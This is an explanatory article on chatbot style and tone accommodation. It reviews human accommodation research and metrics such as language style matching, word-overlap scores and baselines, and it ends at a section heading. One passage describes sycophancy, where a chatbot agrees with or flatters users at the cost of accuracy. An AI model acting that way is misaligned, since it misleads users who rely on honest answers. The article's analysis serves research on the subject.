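# How chatbots match or offset a user's tone and style, and what difference it makes

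## Why people adjust their speech to one another

People change the way they talk depending on who is listening. They slow down for a foreigner, swear less in front of a grandparent, and pick up a colleague's word for a piece of equipment. Chatbots also vary their wording and tone with the user's. Researchers call any such adjustment accommodation, whether it makes the speaker sound more or less like the other party. Those who study accommodation in chatbots have taken much of their vocabulary from research on human conversation, and have inherited its disagreement about why people accommodate.

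People can match another person's way of speaking, move away from it, or keep to their own. *Communication, context, and consequence* (Giles, Coupland and Coupland, 1991) imagines a young man who says to an older one, "Okay, mate, lets get it together at my place around 3:30 tomorrow". The older man disapproves of the tone and answers, "Fine, young man, we'll meet again, at 15:30, at your house tomorrow". He accepts the invitation, but almost all of his wording distances him from the young man. A friend might have matched the young man's style with something like "No worries, mate, see you at yours half three". Someone else might have said "Yes, I can come at half past three" simply because she talks that way to everybody. That last reply is hard to classify without knowing how the speaker usually talks, because it would be a snub from someone who usually jokes and swears. A chatbot developer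 can choose among the same three styles, and a user who sees only one reply will have similar trouble telling whether the chatbot is being cold or always writes that way.

### Moving closer, moving away, staying put

In the 1970s, the social psychologist Howard Giles began developing a theory of why people adjust their speech to one another. *Communication accommodation theory* (Gallois, Ogay and Giles, 2005) traces it to the idea that people use talk to manage their relationships as well as to pass on information. Giles and his collaborators first called it speech accommodation theory, but changed "speech" to "communication" in the 1980s, when they had begun to include gesture, posture and the overall structure of a conversation.

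Convergence, in this theory, means becoming more similar to the other party in wording or style. People often do it without noticing. *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory* (Dragojevic, Gasiorek and Giles, 2016) describes a woman whose temporary illness left her unable to speak above a whisper. To her surprise, people with healthy voices whispered back.

Divergence means making your speech less like the other person's. In a 1977 experiment by Bourhis and Giles, a man with a very English accent asked survey questions of people learning Welsh in a language laboratory. When he called Welsh a "dying language with a dismal future", the learners answered in broader Welsh accents than they had for a neutral question. Some added Welsh words to their replies, and one woman was silent for a while, then gently conjugated a rude verb into the microphone.

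Maintenance means keeping one's usual manner whatever the other party does, and it can be quite deliberate. In a study that Bourhis published in 1984, a woman stopped bilingual pedestrians in downtown Montreal and asked for directions in French. Nearly half of the native English speakers answered her in English. (Reciprocity and compensation are related terms, for answering a change in the other party's behaviour with a change in the same or the opposite direction.)

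When one way of speaking has more prestige than another, a shift can go upward or downward. A job candidate who takes on the interviewer's standard accent converges upward, and a lawyer who picks up a client's street slang converges downward. A shift is symmetrical when both parties make it and asymmetrical when only one does. Van den Berg found that salespeople in Taiwan moved towards their customers' speech more than customers moved towards theirs. Giles and colleagues attributed this to the customers' economic power, and a commercial chatbot is in roughly the same position as those salespeople.

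People can converge on one feature of speech while diverging on another. Bilous and Krauss found that women talking with men moved towards the men's utterance length and rate of interruption, but away from them on laughter. A claim that a speaker or a program "matches" someone therefore needs to name the feature, such as sentence length, warmth, or the rate of small words like pronouns and articles.

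People also adjust their speech to match how they believe the other person talks. Thakerar, Giles and Cheshire recorded pairs of unequal status who sounded alike at the start. The higher-status speakers slowed down and their accents became less standard, while the lower-status speakers sped up and their accents became more standard. Their speech measurably diverged, yet each believed they were converging, because each was adjusting to a stereotype of the other.

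### Approval, understanding and the listener's guess

According to the theory, speakers adjust their speech for two reasons. One is to win approval or, more broadly, to manage their social distance from another person or group. Natalé found in 1975 that speakers with a strong need for approval shifted their loudness and pause length further towards their partner's than speakers with a weak need did. The other reason is to understand and be understood. Convergence usually helps with this, but divergence can too. For example, a person may talk slowly to get someone who is talking too fast to slow down, and a therapist may say less so that the patient says more.

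The evidence for the approval motive is somewhat circular. Giles and colleagues concede that they reach it "largely by inference" from studies of how listeners react. They reason that convergence tends to please listeners and speakers know this from experience, so speakers probably converge in order to please. They also concede that the salespeople in Taiwan may have cared more about making a sale than about being liked. Fowler, Gasiorek and Giles (2025), in *Communication accommodation theory in quantitative research*, found that researchers had not measured the theory's central concepts consistently, so two older studies of "accommodation" may have measured different things. They built a standard questionnaire to fix this.

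Listeners have to guess at a speaker's motive, and that guess, right or wrong, decides much of their reaction. Simard, Taylor and Giles showed this in 1976 with English and French Canadians. Listeners thought better of a speaker who switched to their language when they attributed the switch to a wish to break down cultural barriers than when they attributed it to the pressure of the situation. They also forgave divergence more readily if they believed that circumstances had forced it.

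People can also guess badly wrong about how to adjust their speech, and even sounding exactly like the listener does not guarantee a welcome. Giles and Bourhis studied Black West Indian immigrants in a British city who thought they were adopting the speech of their white neighbours, and who had become indistinguishable from them by ear. The white residents did not take this as a friendly move, because they heard a working-class urban dialect that they were themselves trying to lose.

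### When adjustment goes too far

Over-accommodation is adjustment that goes further than the other party wants. The standard example is the way some younger people speak to older ones, in short, slow, simple sentences, with a sing-song pitch and a "dear" or "sweetie" at the end. Caporael and her colleagues found some nurses using baby talk to groups of residents in care institutions, adjusting to the category "old person in a home" rather than to each resident's abilities. Residents who could still manage for themselves found it demeaning and irritating, while others whose abilities had declined much further found it nurturing.

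Speakers can also offend people by copying them too closely. When Giles and Smith varied how much a speaker converged, listeners liked convergence on speech rate and content, but found it patronising when the speaker also converged on pronunciation. Giles and Smith concluded that each listener prefers a certain amount of convergence and thinks less of a speaker who exceeds it.

People may be a little more tolerant of over-accommodation when it comes from a machine. Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, report an experiment by Edwards, Edwards and Rijhwani in which people rated social robots that over-accommodated more favourably than robots that adjusted too little. They suggest that people give the robot credit for effort. That seems plausible, but the comparison was only with too little adjustment, so it doesn't show that people prefer over-accommodation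 to the right amount.

### Repetition without a motive

Another account explains this adjustment almost entirely without motives. In *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, Pickering and Garrod (2004) start from priming, the tendency of a recently heard word or structure to stay active in the mind and be reused when the hearer next speaks. They call the result alignment, meaning that two speakers come to share the same mental representations. The convergence an observer can hear is the outward sign of this alignment.

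The mechanism works at several levels at once. One is grammar. When Levelt and Kelter telephoned Dutch shopkeepers and asked "At what time does your shop close?", the shopkeepers tended to answer "At five o'clock", but when asked "What time does your shop close?", they tended to answer "Five o'clock". Another is ideas. Garrod and Anderson had pairs of players describe their positions in a maze. If one player described a path, such as "I'm two along, four up", the partner tended to do the same, and if one gave coordinates, such as "I'm at B4", the partner tended to answer in coordinates. Alignment at one level also strengthens alignment at the next. In a 2000 experiment by Branigan and colleagues, people copied the grammar of a partner's picture description considerably more often when they were using the same verb. According to Pickering and Garrod, alignment takes no effort, and speakers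 need to work out what the other is thinking only when it fails. In *Why is conversation so easy?* (2004), Garrod and Pickering use the same mechanism to explain why talking with someone feels easier than giving a speech.

Priming explains the shopkeepers' behavior well, since copying a preposition seems unlikely to win anyone's approval, and speakers in such experiments very rarely notice that they have copied a form. But it explains the Welsh learners' behavior poorly, because hearing an English voice should have made them sound more English. *Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?* (2004) makes a broader criticism, arguing that automatic processes leave much of dialogue unexplained and that some of the other processes involved are less automatic but not fully deliberate.

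In 1996 Brennan and Clark described conceptual pacts, which are temporary and usually unspoken agreements between two people about what to call a thing, and so about how to think of it. In their experiment, one person described cards so that a partner could put them in order. When the cards showed several shoes, the pair needed a word like "pennyloafer" to tell them apart. Later there was only one shoe and "shoe" would have been enough, but they often kept saying "pennyloafer". The terms were specific to the pair, and people in two separate conversations had only about a 10% chance of choosing the same term for the same common object. Metzing and Brennan later found that listeners had trouble when a partner dropped a term the two of them had been using. Horton and Gerrig offer a simpler explanation, that the partner's presence reminds the speaker of the word.

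### When the partner is a machine

Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010) noted in *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* that computers can help separate these accounts, because an experimenter can keep the partner's behaviour fixed and change only what people believe about the partner. If priming causes the adjustment, people should repeat a computer's words and grammar about as much as a human's, provided they pay equal attention to both. If people adjust in order to be understood, they should repeat a computer's more, because they expect it to understand less. If they adjust for social reasons, they should repeat a computer's no more than a human's, since they have no reason to rank a computer above a person socially. By extension, a conceptual pact should apply only to the chatbot with which the user formed it. Someone who has settled on "pennyloafer" with one chatbot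 should keep using the word there but feel free to say "shoe" to another.

The accounts also make different predictions about a machine that matches its user, the most important case for chatbots. Under priming, when the user says "couch" and the machine repeats it, the user becomes still more likely to say "couch", but priming gives the user no reason to like the machine. The social account predicts that the user will like the machine better, even if it has no feelings of its own.

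In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues repeatedly found that people showed social feeling towards computers, in what became known as the computers-as-social-actors research. People avoided criticising a computer directly, and they did more and better work for one that had helped them earlier. When they had to depend on a computer for a shared task, they rated it more highly and judged it more similar to themselves.

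The evidence on whether people match computers as they match people is split. In *Syntactic alignment between computers and people* (2003), participants showed a very strong tendency to repeat their partner's grammar in both conditions, and their beliefs about the partner's mental states did not seem to matter. *Let's Talk about Dialogue* describes work with the same result for grammar and word choice. People matched two synthetic voices equally even though they judged one less competent, and they matched computers no more than they matched humans. These findings favour priming. Yet Branigan and colleagues concluded from their own review that people generally match computers more strongly than they match each other, and that much of the extra matching comes from trying to be understood. In one study they cite, by Bell and colleagues, people sped up when talking to a fast-talking animated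 character, but sped up less when it seemed to have trouble following them, which priming alone would not predict.

The studies may conflict partly because they measure different features of speech. A wrong preposition rarely confuses anyone, but a wrong noun can make a request fail, so beliefs about the partner should affect word choice more than grammar. But the two sides also disagree about word choice, so this cannot be the full explanation. People's beliefs about computers have probably changed too. People who talked to computers in 2010 had good reason to expect misunderstanding, and users of current chatbots have much less. Giles and Gardikiotis write that why people accommodate to machines depends on the context, the person's prior beliefs and how the machine behaves in return.

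### What sets a chatbot's manner

These theories all describe people, and a chatbot produces its replies differently. It uses a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, given the conversation so far. The user's messages are part of that conversation, so their wording and tone affect the prediction. The effect can look like priming, and it doesn't require a wish for approval.

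Instruction tuning and the system prompt also shape how a chatbot writes. Instruction tuning is further training that turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows requests, and it tends to give the assistant a recognisable style of its own. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives the chatbot before the user's first message. A bank might use it to keep replies formal even when a customer writes in slang, while the maker of a companion app might tell the chatbot to reply in slang too.

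## Matching, offsetting and holding steady

A chatbot that answers a swearing customer politely may be polite to everyone, or it may have become more polite because the customer swore. In the 1990s Judee Burgoon, a communication researcher at the University of Arizona, tried to get her field to distinguish such cases. Burgoon, Dillman and Stern (1993) argued in *Adaptation in Dyadic Interaction* that conflicting definitions were holding back the research. In *Reconceptualizing interaction adaptation patterns*, Burgoon, Stern and Dillman (1995) were still sorting through what they called a "morass of labels" that made it very hard to tell whether two studies had found the same thing.

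### What counts as a response

The 1993 paper set out seven criteria for both reciprocity (a change in the same direction as the partner's) and compensation (a change in the opposite direction). The behaviour has to be directed at the partner and prompted by what the partner did, so two people who both start shouting because a fire alarm has gone off are not reciprocating. The behaviour also has to change, so maintenance, in which it stays the same, counts as neither. Only the direction of the change matters, so a slight softening in response to great warmth still counts as reciprocity.

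The other criteria broaden the definitions. The influence can run one way or both ways, and it can be automatic or intentional, so the definitions can apply to chatbots whether or not a language model intends anything. Different behaviours can also count as equivalent if they serve the same function. If a user starts adding heart emojis and the bot's sentences become warmer without any emojis, the bot has reciprocated the warmth.

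Similarity, by contrast, describes two styles at a single moment. Two strangers who both write in clipped lower case are similar even if they have never communicated. Giles's convergence and divergence do involve change, but reciprocity doesn't always make two styles converge, nor does compensation always make them diverge.

### The accommodation slope

A simple formula shows why. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from Burgoon's work:

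reply tone = usual tone + k × (user's tone − user's usual tone)

Tone here runs from −5 (hostile) to +5 (very warm), and k is the accommodation slope, which is how far the reply's tone moves when the user's tone moves by one unit. Take a user whose usual tone is −1 ("Where's my parcel") and a bot whose usual tone is +2 ("Happy to check that for you!"). The gap between them is 3. The parcel still doesn't come, and the user drops to −4 ("Where's my bloody parcel, you useless machine"), a move of −3. The bot's reply depends on k:

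| k | Reply tone | Gap after the drop | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 1 × (−3) = −1 | 3 | Reciprocity |
| 1/3 | 2 + 1/3 × (−3) = +1 | 5 | Reciprocity |
| 0 | 2 + 0 × (−3) = +2 | 6 | Maintenance |
| −1/3 | 2 − 1/3 × (−3) = +3 | 7 | Compensation |

When k = 1/3, the bot reciprocates by cooling from +2 to +1 ("I'll check that now"), but the gap still grows from 3 to 5 because the user moved three units and the bot moved only one. The bot has moved slightly towards the customer, since the gap would have been 6 if it had stayed at +2. But a researcher who compared the gap before and after would report divergence, and might conclude that the bot was pulling away from an angry customer.

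The opposite can happen too. Suppose the user cheers up from −1 to +1, and a bot with k = −1/2 cools from +2 to +1. The bot has compensated, but the two now have the same tone, so a measure of similarity would be at its maximum.

A single straight line is too simple to describe how people respond to each other, and probably too simple for chatbots. In *Attachment styles and reactions to nonverbal involvement change in romantic dyads*, Guerrero and Burgoon (1996) had one member of each couple become much more or much less involved in a conversation. People with a "preoccupied" attachment style, who tend to crave closeness, reciprocated increases more than anyone else and also compensated most for decreases, so their slope was positive for increases and negative for decreases. A chatbot could likewise become warmer with a friendly user and even warmer with an angry one.

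### The bot that is always polite

When k = 0, a bot that answers one user at +2 would answer any user at +2. Its reply to a user at −4 looks like an attempt to calm them, but the contrast comes entirely from the user's anger.

To tell the two apart, we would need the same bot's reply to the same request when the user is calm. If the reply is at +2 both times, the bot is holding steady. If it is at +2 for the calm user and +3 for the angry one, the bot is compensating. If it falls to +1 for the angry user, the bot is reciprocating, even though it is still polite.

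Experiments on people have used the same comparison. In *The effects of communicator characteristics on patterns of reciprocity and compensation*, Burgoon, Olney and Coker (1987) had 51 pairs complete a baseline interview and then a second one, in which one participant became markedly more or less involved. They then looked at whether the partner reciprocated, compensated or did not respond. *Responses to nonverbal intimacy change in romantic dyads*, a study of 100 couples, also included a control condition with no change in intimacy. The control matters because people also change on their own, and someone may become less warm over half an hour out of boredom.

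Matching and offsetting are easier to test in chatbots than in people, because a researcher can run the same conversation twice and change only the tone of the last message, whereas a person would remember the first conversation. But a bot that already scores +5 for warmth with everybody has no room to become warmer, so a real tendency to offset a user's coldness would look like holding steady.

### What people need, expect and want

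Burgoon, Stern and Dillman also wanted to predict which pattern a person would follow, so they developed interaction adaptation theory, which Floyd and Burgoon (1999) describe and test in *Reacting to nonverbal expressions of liking*. According to the theory, people come to a conversation with requirements (what they need), expectations (what they think will happen) and desires (what they would like). A person who is hard of hearing may need the other person to stand close. A fan may want to stand close to a celebrity but expect security to keep them away. A person's requirements, expectations and desires combine into an "interaction position", an overall idea of how the partner ought to behave. The person then compares this with what the partner actually does.

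The theory predicts reciprocity if the partner's behaviour matches the interaction position or is better, and compensation if it is clearly worse. People may overlook a small gap. So a user who wants sympathy about a medical bill, and gets it, should become friendlier in return. If the bot is curt, the same user should at first become friendlier too, to prompt the bot to do the same, because people usually return the treatment they get.

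The theory gives priority to requirements that have not been met. It is much less clear about what happens when people expect one thing and want another, and Floyd and Burgoon designed their experiment partly to find out. They paired each of 96 adults with a stranger of the same sex who was really a trained assistant. The assistant set expectations by being either friendly or cold in the waiting room. The researcher set desires by mentioning a doctoral student behind a one-way window who was recruiting for a tedious second study. Some participants heard that he wanted pairs who liked each other, which gave them a reason to hope to be disliked, and others heard the reverse. The assistant then pretended to like or dislike the participant, while cameras recorded how much the participant smiled, leaned in and made eye contact.

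Participants who wanted to be liked behaved warmly, and those who wanted to be disliked behaved coldly, largely regardless of whether they expected to be liked. But the experiment manipulated desires more strongly than expectations. In a pilot study, the story about the doctoral student moved people's wish to be liked from 1.75 to 6.00 on a seven-point scale. The waiting-room behaviour moved their expectation of being liked only from 4.36 to 5.27, so even the "expect dislike" group was above the midpoint.

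Floyd and Burgoon interpreted the results as compensation, for instance when people who wanted to be disliked responded coldly to a friendly assistant. That interpretation is doubtful under the 1993 definitions, because each assistant kept the same manner throughout the conversation, so people had no change to respond to, and because Floyd and Burgoon's "complementary" behaviour could include simply keeping one's earlier manner.

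People who wanted and expected to be liked averaged 4.78 in warmth with a friendly assistant and 3.61 with a cold one. Those who wanted and expected to be disliked averaged 2.89 and 2.51. Dividing these differences by the differences in the assistants' own warmth gives slopes of about 0.87 and 0.20. These slopes are crude because each group had only about a dozen people, and different people met the friendly and the cold assistants. But both are positive, as are the slopes for the two groups whose wishes and expectations conflicted, so no group moved in the opposite direction to the assistants on average. People's wishes seem to have set how warm they were to begin with, and perhaps how much they adjusted to the assistant.

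For chatbots, the theory is mainly useful for predicting what the user will do, because it isn't clear that a language model needs or wants anything from a conversation. There is little direct evidence that the theory holds for machines. *Who's Leading This Dance?* (Kirkwood, Otmar and Hansia, 2021) applies it to workers wearing powered exoskeletons, who might require a suit that fits and expect it to help with lifting, but the paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

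### Warmth and dominance

So far tone has been a single number. Personality psychologists often use two, placing people's behaviour on a circle with warmth along one axis and dominance along the other. Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues (2025), in *Seamless Interaction*, used this circle to plan more than 4,000 hours of recorded conversations for Meta. They divided the circle into eight stances, including outgoing and friendly (warm and dominant), modest and accommodating (warm and submissive), and arrogant and aggressive (cold and dominant).

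Interpersonal complementarity is the hypothesis that people tend to respond to warmth with warmth and to dominance with submission. Agrawal and colleagues describe a related prediction that encounters generally go more smoothly when partners are alike in warmth but differ in dominance.

One reply can therefore match on one axis and contrast on the other. A user who writes, "hey! no idea where to start with these, could you just pick one for me?" is being warm and submissive. The reply "Sure! Go for the blue one, it'll last longest" matches the warmth and takes the lead. "Aw, I'm not sure either! Which do you fancy?" matches on both axes but doesn't help the user choose. A bot that behaves as the hypothesis predicts has a positive slope k for warmth and a negative k for dominance, so whether it "matches" the user depends on the axis.

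A pair can also be complementary without anyone adjusting. A bot that defers to everybody complements a bossy user, but its slope for dominance is zero. Floyd and Burgoon use "complementary" more broadly, for any response that doesn't match, including coldness in reply to warmth, which would be the opposite of complementary on the circle.

The two theories make the same prediction for friendly users but different predictions for hostile ones. If people tend to align on warmth, they should answer hostility with hostility. Interaction adaptation theory predicts that someone who wanted friendliness and got hostility will compensate by being friendlier. Both could be right if people are usually tempted to return hostility but usually do better by resisting.

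Floyd (1999), in *To Match or Not to Match*, tested whether matching a partner's behavior or resisting it creates a stronger sense of connection. In 48 pairs of students, one student acted warmly or coldly. In two-thirds of the pairs, the other student was told either to copy that student's posture and movements or to do the opposite. Floyd predicted that copying a warm partner and not copying a cold one would create the strongest sense of connection. The copying students' ratings of how much connection they had conveyed partly supported this prediction, but their partners did not feel any more connected.

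### A virtual patient that warms up

In *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that adjusts both its warmth and its dominance. It uses a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by rule. There were five levels of warmth and five of dominance, each with a written description that the program put into the system prompt. The description for one of the less dominant levels, for example, described the model as cautious and preferring to leave decisions to the other person.

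A second language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each user message for warmth and dominance, and the program updated its estimate of the user's current manner. It then chose the bot's next level partly at random. In the settings that Pielage and colleagues found most natural, the bot's current level had half the weight, its default level and the user's manner had a tenth each, and the bot's earlier probabilities had the remaining three-tenths. The bot therefore moved slowly with the user but also tended to return to its default, much like the formula above with a small k. Developers can also reverse the scale on either axis, so that a dominant user pushes the bot towards submission.

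Forty people talked in German to a virtual patient who wanted an appointment and began the conversation dominant and unfriendly. The users were generally warm, and the patient gradually became warm and helpful. Users were submissive at first, as the hypothesis predicts, but most then settled at a moderate level of dominance, and the patient became less dominant over time. In some longer conversations, repeated clashes over appointment times frustrated users, who became more forceful, and the patient sometimes became dominant again instead of giving way. In one 50-turn conversation, the user and the patient alternated in being dominant while their warmth rose and fell together.

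The designers built the patient to adjust, so its half of the exchange is not a discovery. The users' behavior is more interesting but hard to interpret. Pielage and colleagues report no comparison group with a patient who stayed hostile, so nobody knows whether the users would have behaved the same way regardless. There is also no record of how these users talk to a pleasant patient, so those who were warm to a rude one may have been compensating or may simply have been polite people. A bot that is always polite presents the same ambiguity.

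The dominance scores are also very unreliable. On 109 test messages, GPT-4.1 mini gave the same dominance score as human experts only 7% to 10% of the time, depending on the prompt. Random guessing among the eleven possible scores would have matched about 9% of the time. The model did better on warmth, matching the experts exactly 23% to 29% of the time and coming within one point up to 73% of the time. The experts agreed only moderately with each other. The study gives some support to the warmth result in this one scenario, but very little to any result about dominance.

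*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes people who had ordinary conversations with a human-like chatbot called Day over several sessions. Many of them also noticed both sides adjusting, and spoke of "meeting halfway". When users gave short or evasive replies, Day asked for more, which is closer to compensation than to matching. One participant felt "dragged" along by its tempo, while another wanted it to adapt to them more. When both sides keep adjusting, it is hard to tell from a transcript which is responding to the other.

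### Sounding alike and agreeing

Matching someone's style is different from agreeing with them. If a user writes, "lol no way we actually went to the moon", a bot could match the style but reject the opinion by answering, "lol we did though, there's like 380 kilos of moon rock to prove it". A bot can also agree without matching the style, for example by answering "pineapple on pizza is elite, fight me" with "I agree that pineapple is an excellent topping for pizza."

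AI researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy. This is separate from matching their style, so a slope of 1 for slang doesn't necessarily mean that a bot is sycophantic. Even a bot that always uses formal English can be very sycophantic.

Manner and agreement are easy to mix up in an experiment. Floyd's students discussed moral dilemmas, such as what to do about a best friend's unfaithful fiancé. The instructions on copying covered only posture and movement, so a student could copy every lean and gesture while disagreeing completely about the fiancé. But the students told to act warmly were also told to compliment their partner's ideas, so their warm manner came with approval of what the partner said. If the friendlier bot in a chatbot study also endorses more of the users' opinions, there is no way to know whether users liked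 the friendliness or the agreement.

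## How to tell whether a chatbot is matching its user

To tell whether a chatbot is matching its user or writes the same way to everyone, a researcher needs to measure how similar the chatbot's writing is to the user's and compare that score with a baseline.

### Why researchers count small words

Researchers look for style matching by counting function words such as "I", "but" and "the", which a reply can use often or rarely whatever its topic. Topic words are less useful because any useful reply to a question about sourdough will mention flour, whatever its style. *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais, 2011) cites estimates that function words make up only 0.05% of the English vocabulary but about 55% of the words people use. People mostly produce them without thinking, so counting them may reveal unintended adjustments.

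The usual score is language style matching (LSM), which Gonzales, Hancock and Pennebaker (2010) introduced in *Language Style Matching as a Predictor of Social Dynamics in Small Groups* as an automatic measure of verbal mimicry. In its common form, it takes one class of function words at a time and compares the percentage of words from that class in one text (a) with the percentage in the other (b):

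LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

If 6% of the user's words are articles and 4% of the bot's are, the score is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A score of 1 means both use articles at the same rate, and 0 means only one of them uses articles. A gap of two percentage points lowers the score more for types of words that are used less often. Rates of 3% and 1% give 0.5, while 21% and 19% give 0.95.

The overall score is the average of the scores for several word classes. Suppose the same user and bot score 0.5 on pronouns (15% against 5%) and 1 on prepositions (12% each). With the earlier score of 0.8, their average over three classes is (0.8 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or about 0.77. *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models* (Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau, 2025) averages eight classes, including negations and conjunctions. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) adds a ninth,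 quantifiers such as "some" and "few".

No fixed score separates matching from not matching. Durandard and colleagues cite a typical range of 0.83 to 0.94 for human conversations, but human speakers in one of the collections that Blevins and colleagues used averaged only 0.54. Much of the difference probably comes from length, because Blevins and colleagues compared single turns of about 13 words. In a message as short as "Where's my parcel", one word in three is a pronoun, a much higher rate than in longer text.

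Pooling a whole conversation gives steadier rates but loses the order of the turns. If a user starts out chatty and becomes formal while the bot does the reverse, their pooled rates could be identical, giving a score of 1, even though they never matched.

### Counting repeated words

Researchers also measure how many of the user's words the reply repeats. If a user writes "Can you book a table for two?" and the chatbot replies "Sure, a table for two at seven", the reply has seven different words, and four of them ("a", "table", "for" and "two") were in the message. The overlap is 4/7, or 0.57. The novelty, the share of the reply's words that are new, is 3/7, or 0.43. More matching means higher overlap and lower novelty.

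Blevins and colleagues report "token novelty" and treat a lower score as more convergence, but the formula they print measures overlap. Their numbers only make sense as novelty. In their everyday dialogues, real human replies score 0.757 and random lines score 0.789. If those were overlap scores, random lines would repeat more of the message than real replies do.

Word overlap depends heavily on length. The one-word reply "Two?" would score 1, while a 200-word answer that repeated the whole request would score close to 0. Healey, Purver and Howes (2014), in *Divergence in Dialogue*, reduce this problem by accounting for the length of both turns, so that only a verbatim repeat scores 1. Word overlap also misses a lot of style, since a bot could answer slang with different slang and score 0.

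### What the score has to beat

People who have never spoken to each other still use some of the same words. Healey and colleagues replaced one speaker's turns in recordings of everyday British conversations with random lines from elsewhere in the collection. In one example, a speaker said, "it looks a good vehicle yeah". The real reply, "it does very handy", scored 0.14 for word similarity, while the random replacement, "oh we must try it it was so good grilled", scored 0.20.

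A baseline of random pairs like this can overturn a finding. After allowing for repeated words, Healey and colleagues found that people repeated the grammar of the turn they were answering less than expected by chance, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that speakers automatically reuse each other's grammar.

But a random line is usually about something else, so a real reply can be more similar to the message just because it stays on topic. Blevins and colleagues therefore added a human baseline. They had language models write one speaker's next line in existing dialogues, then compared it with the line the human had written at that point. Both lines answer the same message, so the topic can't explain why one is more similar to it than the other.

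The human baseline may be easy to exceed, though. The dialogues came from film scripts, radio interviews and conversations written by English learners, and in the film scripts the real replies showed more matching than random lines on only one of the nine word classes.

A bot's fixed habits can also raise its matching score above both baselines. In one dialogue, a customer said "I will take ten." A human replied "Do you want to add some baby's breath for that?", and a Llama model wrote "Do you want them delivered?" Neither the customer nor the model used a quantifier, and LSM counts that shared absence as a perfect match. (Researchers add 0.0001 to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The word "some" lowers the human reply's quantifier score to 0. Blevins and colleagues found that the model used few quantifiers whether or not the previous line contained one, so at least part of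 its apparent matching was habit.

Researchers can check whether a bot is just writing in its usual style by comparing its replies to one user with messages from other users. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, did this with 1,319 conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They measured how similar each reply was to the message it answered and to a random message from another conversation. If a bot wrote the same way to everyone, its replies would be about equally similar to both. However, the random message was usually on a different topic, so a reply could be more similar to the message it answered just because they shared a topic. Chen and colleagues attribute some of the similarity in coding conversations to this.

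Pseudo-pairs control for topic better. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, studied a game in which one player describes an abstract shape and the other has to find it. They made each pseudo-pair by matching a round from one pair of players with a round from another pair, about the same shape and at a similar stage of the game. The two players in a pseudo-pair have both described the shape before, but never to each other. If real partners share more wording than pseudo-pairs do, they probably picked up the extra shared wording from each other.

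Human partners shared more wording in real pairs than in pseudo-pairs, but GPT-5 agents shared wording in about 98% of turns in both. The agents wrote about 59 words per turn, compared with 7 for the humans, so almost any two agents would have had some wording in common. Scores that close to the maximum could hide a small amount of real matching. Pseudo-pairs are also much easier to build from a game than from ordinary chats, where two users rarely discuss the same thing at the same stage.

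Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues tested whether Twitter users were more likely to use a feature when replying to a message that contained it than they usually were when replying to the same person. Suppose half of a user's messages to a chatbot contain a hedge such as "maybe". The bot hedges in 40% of its replies to those messages and in 20% of its replies to the rest, so its usual rate is 30%. Its accommodation score is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. A bot that hedged in 30% of its replies whether or not the user hedged would score 0, so this method also removes the effect of fixed habits. But it doesn't fully remove the effect of topic, because some subjects make both sides hedge.

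### From tone labels to a slope

Tone is harder to measure than the use of articles such as "a" and "the". Researchers usually ask people, or use a sentiment classifier or language model, to label each message as negative, neutral or positive, or to give it a numerical score. The labels can be wrong. A classifier might label "I'm so sorry, your parcel is lost" as negative because the news is bad, even though the tone is kind.

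A transition table then shows how often each user tone leads to each reply tone. Here is an invented one for a bot that is nearly always cheerful, counting negative as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as +1:

| User's tone | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies | Average reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (−1) | 0% | 10% | 90% | +0.9 |
| Neutral (0) | 0% | 10% | 90% | +0.9 |
| Positive (+1) | 0% | 10% | 90% | +0.9 |

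A researcher estimates the accommodation slope by regression, which fits a straight line to the reply tones. When each row has the same number of messages, the slope is the average reply tone for positive messages minus the average for negative ones, divided by 2, the number of steps from negative to positive. Here the slope is (0.9 − 0.9)/2 = 0, which means maintenance. Someone who read only the top row could mistake this for compensation.

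Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, built a real table by putting 52 questions to GPT-4, each in a negative, a neutral and a positive version. The last column here applies the same scoring:

| Prompt's tone | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies | Average reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (−1) | 11.5% | 53.8% | 34.6% | +0.23 |
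| Neutral (0) | 11.5% | 73.1% | 15.4% | +0.04 |
| Positive (+1) | 1.9% | 48.1% | 50.0% | +0.48 |

The average reply was more positive for both negative and positive prompts than for neutral ones, so the slope is worth calculating separately for each side. It is about −0.19 between negative and neutral prompts, and +0.44 between neutral and positive ones. A single straight line across all three has a slope of (0.48 − 0.23)/2, or about 0.125, which looks like weak reciprocity and hides the change in direction.

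These figures illustrate the method but are poor evidence about tone. GPT-4 labelled its own answers, following instructions to judge whether each took an affirmative, negative or neutral position on the question. One negative prompt included the words "dubious to say that coffee improves concentration". An answer to that prompt could be labelled "positive" simply because it disagreed with the user about coffee.

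The paper's numbers also conflict. Its totals list 44 positive and 21 negative replies, but its table implies 52 and 13. The abstract says that about 14% of negative prompts got negative answers, but that is the share for all 156 prompts.

Asking the same question in several tones is still a better design than using ordinary chat logs. In logs, angry users tend to have different problems from happy ones, so a slope could reflect the problems instead of the anger. Cheerful people may also choose cheerful bots, which would produce a positive slope even if no bot adjusted its tone. Measuring each message against that user's usual tone corrects for the choice of bot, but not for the link between anger and the type of problem.

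Three labels are also very coarse. Friendly and extremely friendly replies both count as +1, so the slope can miss a real change.

### Who adapted, and whether the user noticed

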